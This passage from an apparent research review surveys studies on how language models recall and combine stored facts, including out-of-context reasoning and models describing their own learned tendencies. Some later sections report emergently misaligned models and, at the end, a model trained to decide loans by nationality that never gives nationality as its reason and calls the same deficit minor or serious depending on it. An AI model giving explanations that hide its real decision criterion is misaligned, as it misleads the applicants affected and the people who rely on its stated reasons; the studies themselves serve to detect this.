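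Their first explanation is that a longer text gives the model more computation, whatever its content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it matched the original length. On a single attempt, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode doesn't explain the whole benefit.

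Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 when it didn't think first. It gave the correct year, 2018, both after thinking that contained no useful facts and after the repeated phrase. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of such filler and then declined, and no amount of filler matched real thinking across many attempts.

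The other explanation is that, while thinking, the model writes down facts that help it recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each piece of thinking, deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking across many attempts, and they helped much more than meaningless text of the same length. When the facts replaced the original thinking, with thinking mode still on, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full thinking.

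For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but when it thought first, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When the researchers removed the statement that gave the answer and supplied only the remaining facts, the model again answered correctly. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Listing the earlier kings turns the question into a text to complete, which is close to how the model probably learned the answer.

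Which of the two mechanisms matters more depends on the measure. In another part of the study, the model's ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on a single attempt, only slightly higher than with filler. If the questions were the same, extra computation provided most of the gain on a single attempt. The written facts mattered more for finding a correct answer at least once in many attempts.

Cues that a model writes for itself are risky because it may make up the facts in them. Gekhman and colleagues used another model with web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking. The next table shows how often the final answer was correct.

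| Question set | All checked facts were correct | At least one fact was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Harder questions may lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with invented facts were still less accurate, but the difference was much smaller. The researchers fitted a line predicting accuracy with invented facts from accuracy without them, and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would be expected if invented facts made no difference, but random variation can also push the slope below 1, and some of the rates came from as few as ten attempts. The study therefore gives only modest evidence that an invented fact causes a wrong answer.

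Filtering could still be useful. Selecting only attempts whose stated facts passed the check would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But the checker needs web access, and could often use it to look up the answer directly.

### Training a model to recall

If thinking helps a model recall facts, reinforcement learning might teach it to think in ways that help more. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, on trivia questions. The model attempted each question eight times without access to documents. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, and the right answer among other words earned 0.5. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote while thinking.

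| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, used for training | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The TriviaQA test questions were not used in training. These scores allow some variation in how the model phrases its answer. With exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase probably came from learning to give short answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts raised the more lenient score only to 63.8%, so reinforcement learning did more than teach the model to imitate its past successes.

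The improvement was much smaller on other question sets, and the change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt also found no clear improvement in the quality of the thinking. The trained model's thinking was slightly longer, and it often reached the right answer sooner instead of exploring related facts. They didn't test which facts the model had encoded, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better recall rather than better guesses. The very low SimpleQA score might mean that the model can't recall those facts or that it never stored them.

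Recall can also improve when fine-tuning gives a new meaning to something the model learned by rote. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained existing language models on pairs of invented names with a meaningless symbol between them. In one pair, Cody Ross was meant to be Gene Finley's mother, but the training text didn't say so. Each of five relationships had its own symbol and 100 pairs, which the model repeated 20 times.

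They then fine-tuned the model on 50 pairs per relationship using an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" For Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy on new wordings of the questions rose from 36% to 76%. The model could also answer questions about pairs not used in the fine-tuning, and in languages other than English. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, also improved.

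In a separate test with 100 invented authors, the model was fine-tuned for eight rounds on a single example, made up of one pair and one question. It then answered the same question correctly for all the authors and scored about 75% on new wordings. Fine-tuning worked better after more rote learning. With 50 examples and one round of fine-tuning, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three repetitions of the pairs and 98% after ten.

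This is a counterexample to the view that a model can't reuse what it has learned by rote. It is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because the two studies gave the models different cues. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the birth date, home town and university stood between the name and the employer. Wu and colleagues put the symbol directly between the two names, so the model could learn which second name follows a given first name and the symbol. Fine-tuning then only had to connect the symbol with the question. The method failed when they trained on the pairs without the symbol. Wu and colleagues' models had also already learned ordinary language, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's had seen only biographies before fine-tuning.

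The model still had difficulty reversing facts it had memorised. After it had memorised mother-child pairs in one direction, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on reversed questions about some of the pairs. Its accuracy on reversed questions about the other pairs rose from 0% to 26%. When the original fact was in the context, the model answered every reversed question correctly.

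## Using stored knowledge in new inferences

A model that can recall two facts separately may still be unable to combine them. Suppose it learned from one document that Maud Tessel designed the lighthouse at Orrin Point, and from another that Orrin Point is on the island of Sarn. To answer "Which island has a lighthouse designed by Tessel?", it has to get from Tessel to Orrin Point and then from Orrin Point to Sarn. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Orrin Point, which the question doesn't mention, is the bridge entity. In the earlier test of use, the second fact was in the context, but here both facts are in the weights.

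Before testing whether a model can combine two facts, a tester has to check that it can recall each one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the term "compositionality gap" to Press and colleagues, who used it for cases where a model knows both facts but fails the two-hop question that combines them.

The tester also has to rule out answers that a model can give without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could combine the fact that she was born in 1984 with the fact that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer "the United States" because the country often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer. Yang and colleagues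 therefore exclude questions if the person and the answer might have appeared together in training, though using invented facts is an even safer way to rule out these shortcuts.

### Why a single forward pass may fail

In a forward pass, the layers run in a fixed order and each has its own weights. Earlier research, summarised in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that models resolve the first hop in earlier layers and the second in later ones. This order can stop a model from using a fact it has stored. Suppose a model works out "Orrin Point" by layer 18, but the weights that connect Orrin Point with Sarn are in layer 10. If a user asks directly about Orrin Point, the name is in the input and layer 10 can supply the connection. In the two-hop question, layer 10 has already run by the time the name is available.

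A chain of thought avoids this problem, because the next forward pass starts at the first layer with "Orrin Point" already in the context.

The model could also answer in one pass if it held a second copy of the fact in its later layers, but ordinary training on single facts does little to produce one. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and on some of the two-hop conclusions that follow from them. The networks learned to draw new conclusions through grokking, long after they had memorised the facts, but not from facts that had never been part of a two-hop training example. This fits the idea that a network makes a second copy of a fact only after training on examples that combine it with another.

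Another possible remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers, including layer 10, more than once. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested this with bridge entities that appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of the questions correctly. They then designed three looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word, much as if the model had written it down. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. But when one of these networks was trained on every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

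So a second turn works only if the first result reaches the second lookup in a form that the lookup can use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar problem in language models, where the higher layers often fail to use a correctly retrieved bridge entity.

Some models can use stored knowledge in new inferences. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B lists of paired items without stating the link between them, such as national parks followed by the capitals of their countries. After 20 examples, the model completed new pairs with high accuracy, and there was evidence that it inferred the link (here, the country) before the answer.

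### Simple operations on a known fact

A model can struggle to apply even a simple operation to a fact it knows. Allen-Zhu and Li again used their invented biographies, this time varying the wording and order enough for the models to recall nearly every birth date and 98% of university subjects. They fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people, such as whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even month, and tested them on questions about others. They also gave each of the 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about the scores.

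One version of the training used only the answers. In another, a written hint came before half of the answers, so that the model would write "October" before "Yes". The next table shows percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on 50,000 people.

| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer, no hints in training | Immediate answer, hints in training | Answer after writing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
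| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Was one person born later in the year than another? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| What is the remainder when the subject's score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Is one person's subject luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between the two subjects' scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

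The last column shows that the models had stored the facts and learned the operations. But they could apply an operation to a fact only if they wrote the fact down first. Practice with hints barely helped when the models had to answer immediately. Fine-tuning them beforehand to recall each fact also made little difference.

The models did better on birth months, but they needed a lot of training for a rule with only 12 cases. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning set, their immediate answers about whether a birth month was even were right 75.9% of the time. When comparing the luckiness of subjects, larger models did little better than guessing, even with 2.5 million training examples. Subjects may be harder because each question involves an unstated second step, since the model has to recall the person's subject and then that subject's score.

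Allen-Zhu and Li added meaningless words before the answer to give the model extra computation, but saw no noticeable difference. Similar filler did help Gemini-2.5-Flash recall single facts.

They also tested GPT-4, which gave the right birth date for 99% of 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. When it had to say immediately whether someone was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. Yet it could tell whether two numbers up to 12 had an even sum, without writing out the sum. Those numbers were in the context, so the difficulty lay in operating on a fact that GPT-4 first had to retrieve from its weights.

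GPT-4 did better when asked which of two people was born earlier. It was right for 81.6% of all pairs, 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that this reflects the number of relevant examples in its training data. Dates within one decade are also closer together, so a model with only approximate knowledge of when people lived would order them less reliably.

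In a version published at a 2025 conference, Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 still failed on the same kinds of question, and suggest that the weakness may be inherent in generative language models. They give individual examples for these newer models rather than measured failure rates, so the claim needs testing on larger sets of questions.

### Two-hop questions in larger models

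Mikita Balesni and colleagues, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models answered two-hop questions about these facts well with a chain of thought. Without it, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, a model might learn that an invented person's favourite city is Lisbon and then name the country that city is in.

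The layers in which a fact is available may explain this. Pretraining presents a real fact, such as which country Lisbon is in, in thousands of different settings, including some where the model has to infer the city first. It may therefore make the fact available in later layers, whereas a short round of fine-tuning on an invented fact probably doesn't. Balesni and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

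Newer models do much better with real facts. *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports results on a new set of questions that models had to answer immediately. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
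|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

The element question would be hard to answer by association, because few texts are likely to mention both Tesla's age and radon. Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions is hard to explain if models generally can't combine stored facts in one pass. But even this model missed two fifths of the two-hop questions. Newer models don't always do better either, since Claude Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

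Redwood Research used facts that models had already learned, so its results don't conflict with those of Balesni and colleagues on pairs of new facts. A model may be able to combine facts that appeared in many forms in its training data but still fail to combine two that it learned recently.

A later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu, 2026) suggests that the ability develops slowly. The test put three birth years in the context, along with three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. A model had to follow one of those links to find a birth year, and guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. These models had only general pretraining and no fine-tuning to reason, but the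 result shows that a model can have the facts in its context and still fail to combine them in a single pass.

### Moving a fact to another layer

If the problem is that knowledge isn't available in the right layer, moving it there should help. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested this on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 6% of questions about these facts. The researchers fine-tuned them on 1,000 single facts at a time, then asked two kinds of question that were not in the training data.

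A chaining question takes two hops to answer. For example, the model learned that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then had to name the drug that targets a protein embryos express. In an intersection question, the model must find what two things have in common. For example, it learned that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, along with a distracting fact about a side effect of acitretin. It then had to name the protein that carries both.

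Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the single biomedical facts, so it should have known both facts for about 99% of the chaining questions, but it answered only 12.4% of them correctly. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap. The model answered 77.4% of the intersection questions correctly, but these are a weaker test because recalling either fact is enough to give the answer.

To look for the missing knowledge, the researchers used a method they call self-patching. It resembles the swaps used on the chess and arithmetic networks, but the replacement numbers come from the same question, so they add no outside information. For the question about embryos, it works as follows.

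1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the internal numbers at the word "embryo" after one layer, the source.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and stop at another layer, the target.
3. Overwrite the numbers at "embryo" in the target layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the rest of the forward pass continue, and check whether the model now gives the right drug.
5. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

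The next table gives the percentages of biomedical questions that the models answered correctly. "Moved" means that at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

| Model | Single facts | Chaining | Chaining, moved | Intersection | Intersection, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 79.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
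| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 87.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 81.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 92.1 |

On the academic facts, chaining started lower, at 4.6–8.2%, and rose to 18.2–31.0%.

The higher figures are an upper bound, not the score of a usable method. For each question, Dai and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a success if any pair produced the known answer. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so it had 1,296 chances per question. As a control, they inserted numbers from an unrelated question, and this model reached only 18.4%. But the control replaced numbers only within the same layer, which allowed just 36 chances. Some of the difference between 18.4% and 54.2% may therefore come from the larger number of attempts.

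Other evidence suggests that luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The pairs that worked followed a clear pattern, in which numbers from early or late layers helped when moved into middle ones. The pattern was similar when the saved numbers came from the question the model had trained on, such as which protein embryos express. In a separate test, moving the numbers at the named entity helped far more than moving those at a random word.

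Moving numbers from an early layer to a middle one helped, which would be unexpected if the only problem were that the first result arrived too late. Dai and colleagues propose instead that the model stores new facts wherever it can most easily fit them, and that these facts don't reliably reach the middle layers that combine them.

They also repeated the scan during training runs that taught a model only the facts needed for one question. Before the model had memorised the facts, moving numbers rarely helped. Around the time it had memorised them, some pairs of layers began to work, although the model still failed without help. In successful runs, more and more pairs worked until the model could answer by itself. In the other runs, the number of working pairs stopped growing before the model reached that point.

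Dai and colleagues think it stops because the model already answers the single-fact questions correctly. The loss is then close to zero, so the gradient is too small to change the weights much more. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued similarly in 1993 that nothing drives a network to reorganise its knowledge once its outputs are right.

Neither larger models nor written reasoning steps closed the gap. When the prompt asked for two reasoning steps, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 39.0% of chaining questions correctly, up from 12.4% but still far below what its recall of single facts would allow. Its score on intersection questions fell from 77.4% to 39.8%. That drop may partly be due to formatting, because answers without the label "Answer:" were marked wrong and the model had just been fine-tuned for 50 rounds to reply without steps.

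### A training remedy

The scans suggested a change to training. Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the internal numbers for an entity in a middle layer towards those in a later layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, \frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

h_mid and h_late are the numbers at the entity's name halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. λ sets how strongly the added term pulls h_mid towards h_late. Training treats h_late as fixed, so only the earlier layers change to reduce the difference. The added term keeps supplying a gradient after the model has memorised the answers. The model trains only on single facts and needs no help from the researchers when it answers.

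With λ at 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3-billion-weight version. It rose less for two Llama models, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Recall of single facts hardly changed. Chaining accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons between matched training runs. Applying the same term to the words before the entity had no effect, so it matters where the term is applied.

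This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the scan alone, because the same pair of layers has to work for every question, and in three of the four models that pair was fixed in advance. But the remedy is modest. The models still failed more than 80% of the chaining questions, and Dai and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

### Learning something useful for a later task

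Two-hop failures may be one case of a broader problem. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) defines latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful for a different one later. The term comes from experiments with rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right places, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

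Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack the ability to use stored knowledge in new inferences. Training on a text improves a model's performance on the task that the text presents. It doesn't generally prepare the model for another question that could be answered from the same text, even if the model has learned to answer such questions about other texts.

They tested this by training networks from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. For example, codebook K17 might turn A into q, B into m and C into z. Some training documents listed all of K17's pairs, and others showed messages encoded with K17. For certain codebooks, some symbols, such as C, never appeared in the messages. The networks then had to encode a message made up of those symbols without seeing the list.

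The network could recite the list and could encode C correctly with the list in its context. Without the list, its accuracy on the test was close to zero. The association between C and z was in the weights but wasn't available in the encoding task. A lack of layers for two lookups can't easily explain this, because encoding C requires only that one association, which the network also produces when it recites the list.

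The researchers found the same pattern with reversed relations. Their networks learned thousands of relations in both directions and could reverse a new relation when it appeared in the context, but they failed to reverse 200 relations that they had been trained on in only one direction.

They also built mazes with 20 objects each. An agent practised finding 15 of the objects and often passed the other five. When it later had to go to one of those five, it did much worse than with the 15, although it sometimes got there by chance while wandering through the maze. Its training had also included reproducing what it saw, so it hadn't ignored the five objects.

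### Bringing the experience back into the context

Lampinen and colleagues propose that models also need something like episodic memory, which lets people recall a particular experience. Before the networks answered, the researchers gave them a relevant document from their training data, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. With this help, the networks performed very well on the codebook and reversal tests. In the mazes, the agents improved but remained far from perfect. Irrelevant documents alone helped little.

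The networks also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When the researchers removed training documents that contained, for example, both a relation and its reverse, accuracy fell to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even with the right document in the context. Language models are trained on many documents that restate or apply earlier parts of the same text, which may be why they can use a retrieved page flexibly.

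These experiments used oracle retrieval, meaning the experimenters guaranteed that a useful document would be there. A real system has to find that document among millions, and the question may not mention anything that identifies it. For example, if a user asks for an island with a lighthouse by Tessel, a search program has nothing connecting the question to Orrin Point until it finds the first document.

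A chain of thought can act as a kind of retrieval from the weights. The network that can recite K17 could, in principle, write out the list and then use that text to encode the message. This only works for documents the network can reproduce from memory, and it must first identify K17 as useful to recite.

### Fine-tuning compared with in-context learning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues had already compared giving a model new information in context with fine-tuning it on that information. They used pretrained language models instead of networks trained from scratch, and tested reversals, syllogisms (two-step logical inferences) and facts that follow from membership of a category. They report that the models could readily reverse a relation given in context but couldn't do so after fine-tuning on it.

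One solution is to have a model draw inferences from a document in its context, then add them to the fine-tuning data. A developer might add "Sarn has a lighthouse by Tessel" to the two original facts. This amortises the computation by moving it from the moment of the question to training. But somebody has to guess which inferences will be useful, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. A thousand facts can form 499,500 pairs. With retrieval, the choice of which facts to combine can wait until someone asks the question.

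In *Latent learning*, the advantage of retrieval was smaller when the training data contained strong associations. A network never trained on the statement that eagles have wings can still infer it if eagles appear in the same kinds of sentences as other birds. With many such associations, even networks without retrieval did fairly well on reversals and other new questions. When the researchers removed most of these associations, accuracy fell for networks with and without retrieval.

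Learning in the weights can work better than learning in context. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the numbers that represent each symbol at the network's input. The models learned statements such as "v1 is less than v2" and "v2 is less than v3", then had to say whether v1 is less than v3.

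With only the minimum information, both models averaged 45% across several kinds of relation, which was inconclusive. With additional examples, Llama averaged 65% and Mistral 60%, compared with 49% for a baseline that followed the proportions of "yes" and "no" in training. On most tests, the models did better with this training than with the statements in the context. However, the additional examples made some questions considerably easier. If the training data include the statement that v3 is not less than v1, a model can conclude that v1 is less than v3 without a chain of comparisons.

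For the "less than" relation, accuracy was higher when the symbols were further apart, even though a step-by-step inference would need more steps. This suggests that training had arranged the symbols roughly along a line in the model's internal representation, where distant positions are easy to tell apart. A model with this kind of representation can answer a new question without retrieving the separate statements. Such a representation would also explain why GPT-4 was better at ordering birth dates spread across half a century than those within a decade.

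### Facts about fictional chatbots

Another 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues, *Taken out of context*, seems to contradict the claim that models can't use latent information. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One document might state that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German, even though the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

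This looks like a two-hop inference that changes what the model does. It is also harder to explain as ordinary recall, because the model had to perform the described behaviour instead of repeating the description.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations may be enough to lead the model to the answer, even if it needs several of them. "Latent AI" could make "Pangolin" more active inside the network, and "Pangolin" could make German more likely, without anything resembling a deduction. They also point out that success rates in such studies are usually low. They consider the question open and leave it to future work to find the boundary between these successes and the failures in their own experiments.

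In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to the chatbot that shows it. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Pangolin answered in German, Albatross answered yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then showed a model some behaviour and asked which chatbot it was.

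The researchers then showed the model a conversation containing replies in the style of one chatbot and asked the model its name and how it behaves. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time with no replies, so the German replies added about 35 points. It couldn't reliably identify Albatross or Axolotl, and it was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style than without it. GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

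One success in six combinations of model and chatbot is limited evidence for a general ability. German text is also easy to recognise, and a direct association between German words and the name Pangolin could explain the result. Replies with many words that begin with a vowel are harder to recognise and would give a weaker cue.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. The copy that had first learned the descriptions averaged 50% such words after four rounds, while a copy without them needed seven. Knowing the description seems to have made the behaviour easier to learn. From the third round onwards, the first copy also called itself Axolotl more often than it used the other names. However, it used the name less as training went on, and by the sixth round it did so less often than at the start.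 The model may have been forgetting the descriptions while it learned the behaviour they described.

Imran and colleagues consider two mechanisms that could produce the name Pangolin. The model might infer "this chatbot replies in German" from the conversation and then retrieve the name that goes with that description, or the examples, descriptions and name might simply activate one another. They suggest questions that would distinguish the two, such as which chatbot would not have written these replies, or whether the model's own name is that of an amphibian. Association alone should fail on these, because the name it activates is the wrong answer to the first question and only a step towards answering the second.

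## Describing what was learned

In the experiments with fictional chatbots, the training text described a behaviour and the model had to act on the description. Researchers have also tested the opposite case, in which training provides only examples and the model has to describe what they have in common. A model that multiplies well but has never read an explanation of long multiplication would need this ability in order to describe its method.

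Discussions of whether models know themselves tend to mix three abilities. A model may be able to state a rule it inferred from many training examples, such as that the operation glim doubles the first number and adds the second. It may be able to state its learned tendencies, such as a preference for risky bets. It may also be able to detect something about its current state, such as that researchers have just altered its internal numbers. Training teaches a model rules and tendencies but not its current state, so evidence that it can detect that state bears only indirectly on whether it can access what it learned in training.

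### Rules inferred from scattered examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old, could state something that no single training example contains. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the model draws a general conclusion from training data that isn't in its context.

In one task, researchers gave five cities code names. Paris became City 50337, for instance, and one training example was that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance places a city somewhere on a circle. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules one of them out. The examples used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

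Ten copies of GPT-3.5 were fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples per city, then asked which city each code name stood for. With no distances in their context and no chain of thought, they named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries, so they could combine the inferred location with what they already knew. But they estimated distances to nearby cities poorly, perhaps because training had never required such short distances.

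The next table summarises the results for GPT-3.5 on all five tasks.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from a code-named city to known cities | The city's real name | Correct 56% of the time |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names | A definition of each function | Succeeded for most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
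| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | Average probability of 80% on the right value |
| Coins | Single coin flips | The chance of heads, such as 0.7 or 0.8 | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities revealed the right bias in 22 of 24 cases |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions produced them | Low accuracy, but better than the baseline |

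The functions task closely resembles the test for glim. Each training example was a short program that printed one output, such as 6 for the input 19 when the hidden function divides by 3 and rounds down. The researchers never trained the models on questions about definitions. To rule out lucky guesses, they checked how often a model gave the same definition when asked about a different function. The models also did well with rules such as x + 883, which are probably rare in pretraining data, but had more trouble with functions that multiply by one number and add another.

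The models could also find the input that gives a particular output, although training had shown them only the forward direction. Models trained in only one direction usually fail to reverse facts about people. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that functions are easier to reverse because the model can apply what it already knows about inverting them, whereas no general rule leads from a composer's name to the title of a composition. Combining functions was harder. The models exceeded the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two functions, even though training had included such combinations of other functions.

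When the researchers instead put up to 200 training examples in the context, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it did after fine-tuning. They didn't allow a chain of thought, and the fine-tuned models had trained on thousands of examples, but increasing the number of examples in the context from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement. The fine-tuned models therefore probably didn't recall their training examples and work out the rule when asked. They seem to have inferred the rule during training and kept a conclusion they could state, but not the examples.

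GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but the researchers still describe the ability as unreliable. Each model was also trained on a special dataset with one narrow task. Ordinary pretraining mixes the relevant examples with a huge amount of other text, which could make the inference harder, although the greater variety could also help.

### Learned tendencies

Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), tested whether models can also describe their own learned behaviour. They fine-tuned models on choices such as whether to take a small guaranteed reward or a 50% chance of a large one. The training answers consistently favoured the gamble but never labelled it as risky. When later asked about themselves, the models reported a preference for risk. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that another model, fine-tuned to write code with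 security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. It also repeated a third experiment based on a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using it. The researchers then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say, or asked for a dictionary definition of that word. The models described their training correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82% about insecure code, and 72% and 68% about two secret words.

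A model's description of itself can also change when further training changes its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned it again to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions did, even though the context contained no examples of their behaviour. A stock phrase from pretraining couldn't explain why the ratings rose and then fell.

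General knowledge of how language models behave could still help with such questions. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by having models predict both their own answers and those of other models, for example by naming the fifth word of an answer before writing it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But this doesn't necessarily show special access. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) cites research by Siyuan Song and colleagues on judgements about language, in which similarity between models explained most of a model's advantage in reporting on itself.

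### Explanations that omit the learned criterion

A model that can describe a tendency when asked may still leave it out when explaining a decision. *Do Models Say What They Learn?*, a preliminary study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion weights. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make it approve every loan application from a Canadian and reject every one from an American. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation, but the reward didn't depend on the reasons it gave.

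After training, the model's recommendations matched the applicant's nationality about 99.5% of the time on 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason, though it mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, usually while summarising the application. That rate was almost the same before training, at 42.8%.

In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model wrote that the small deficit was no great concern and recommended approval when the applicant was Canadian. When the researchers changed only the nationality, it called the same deficit a serious risk and recommended rejection.

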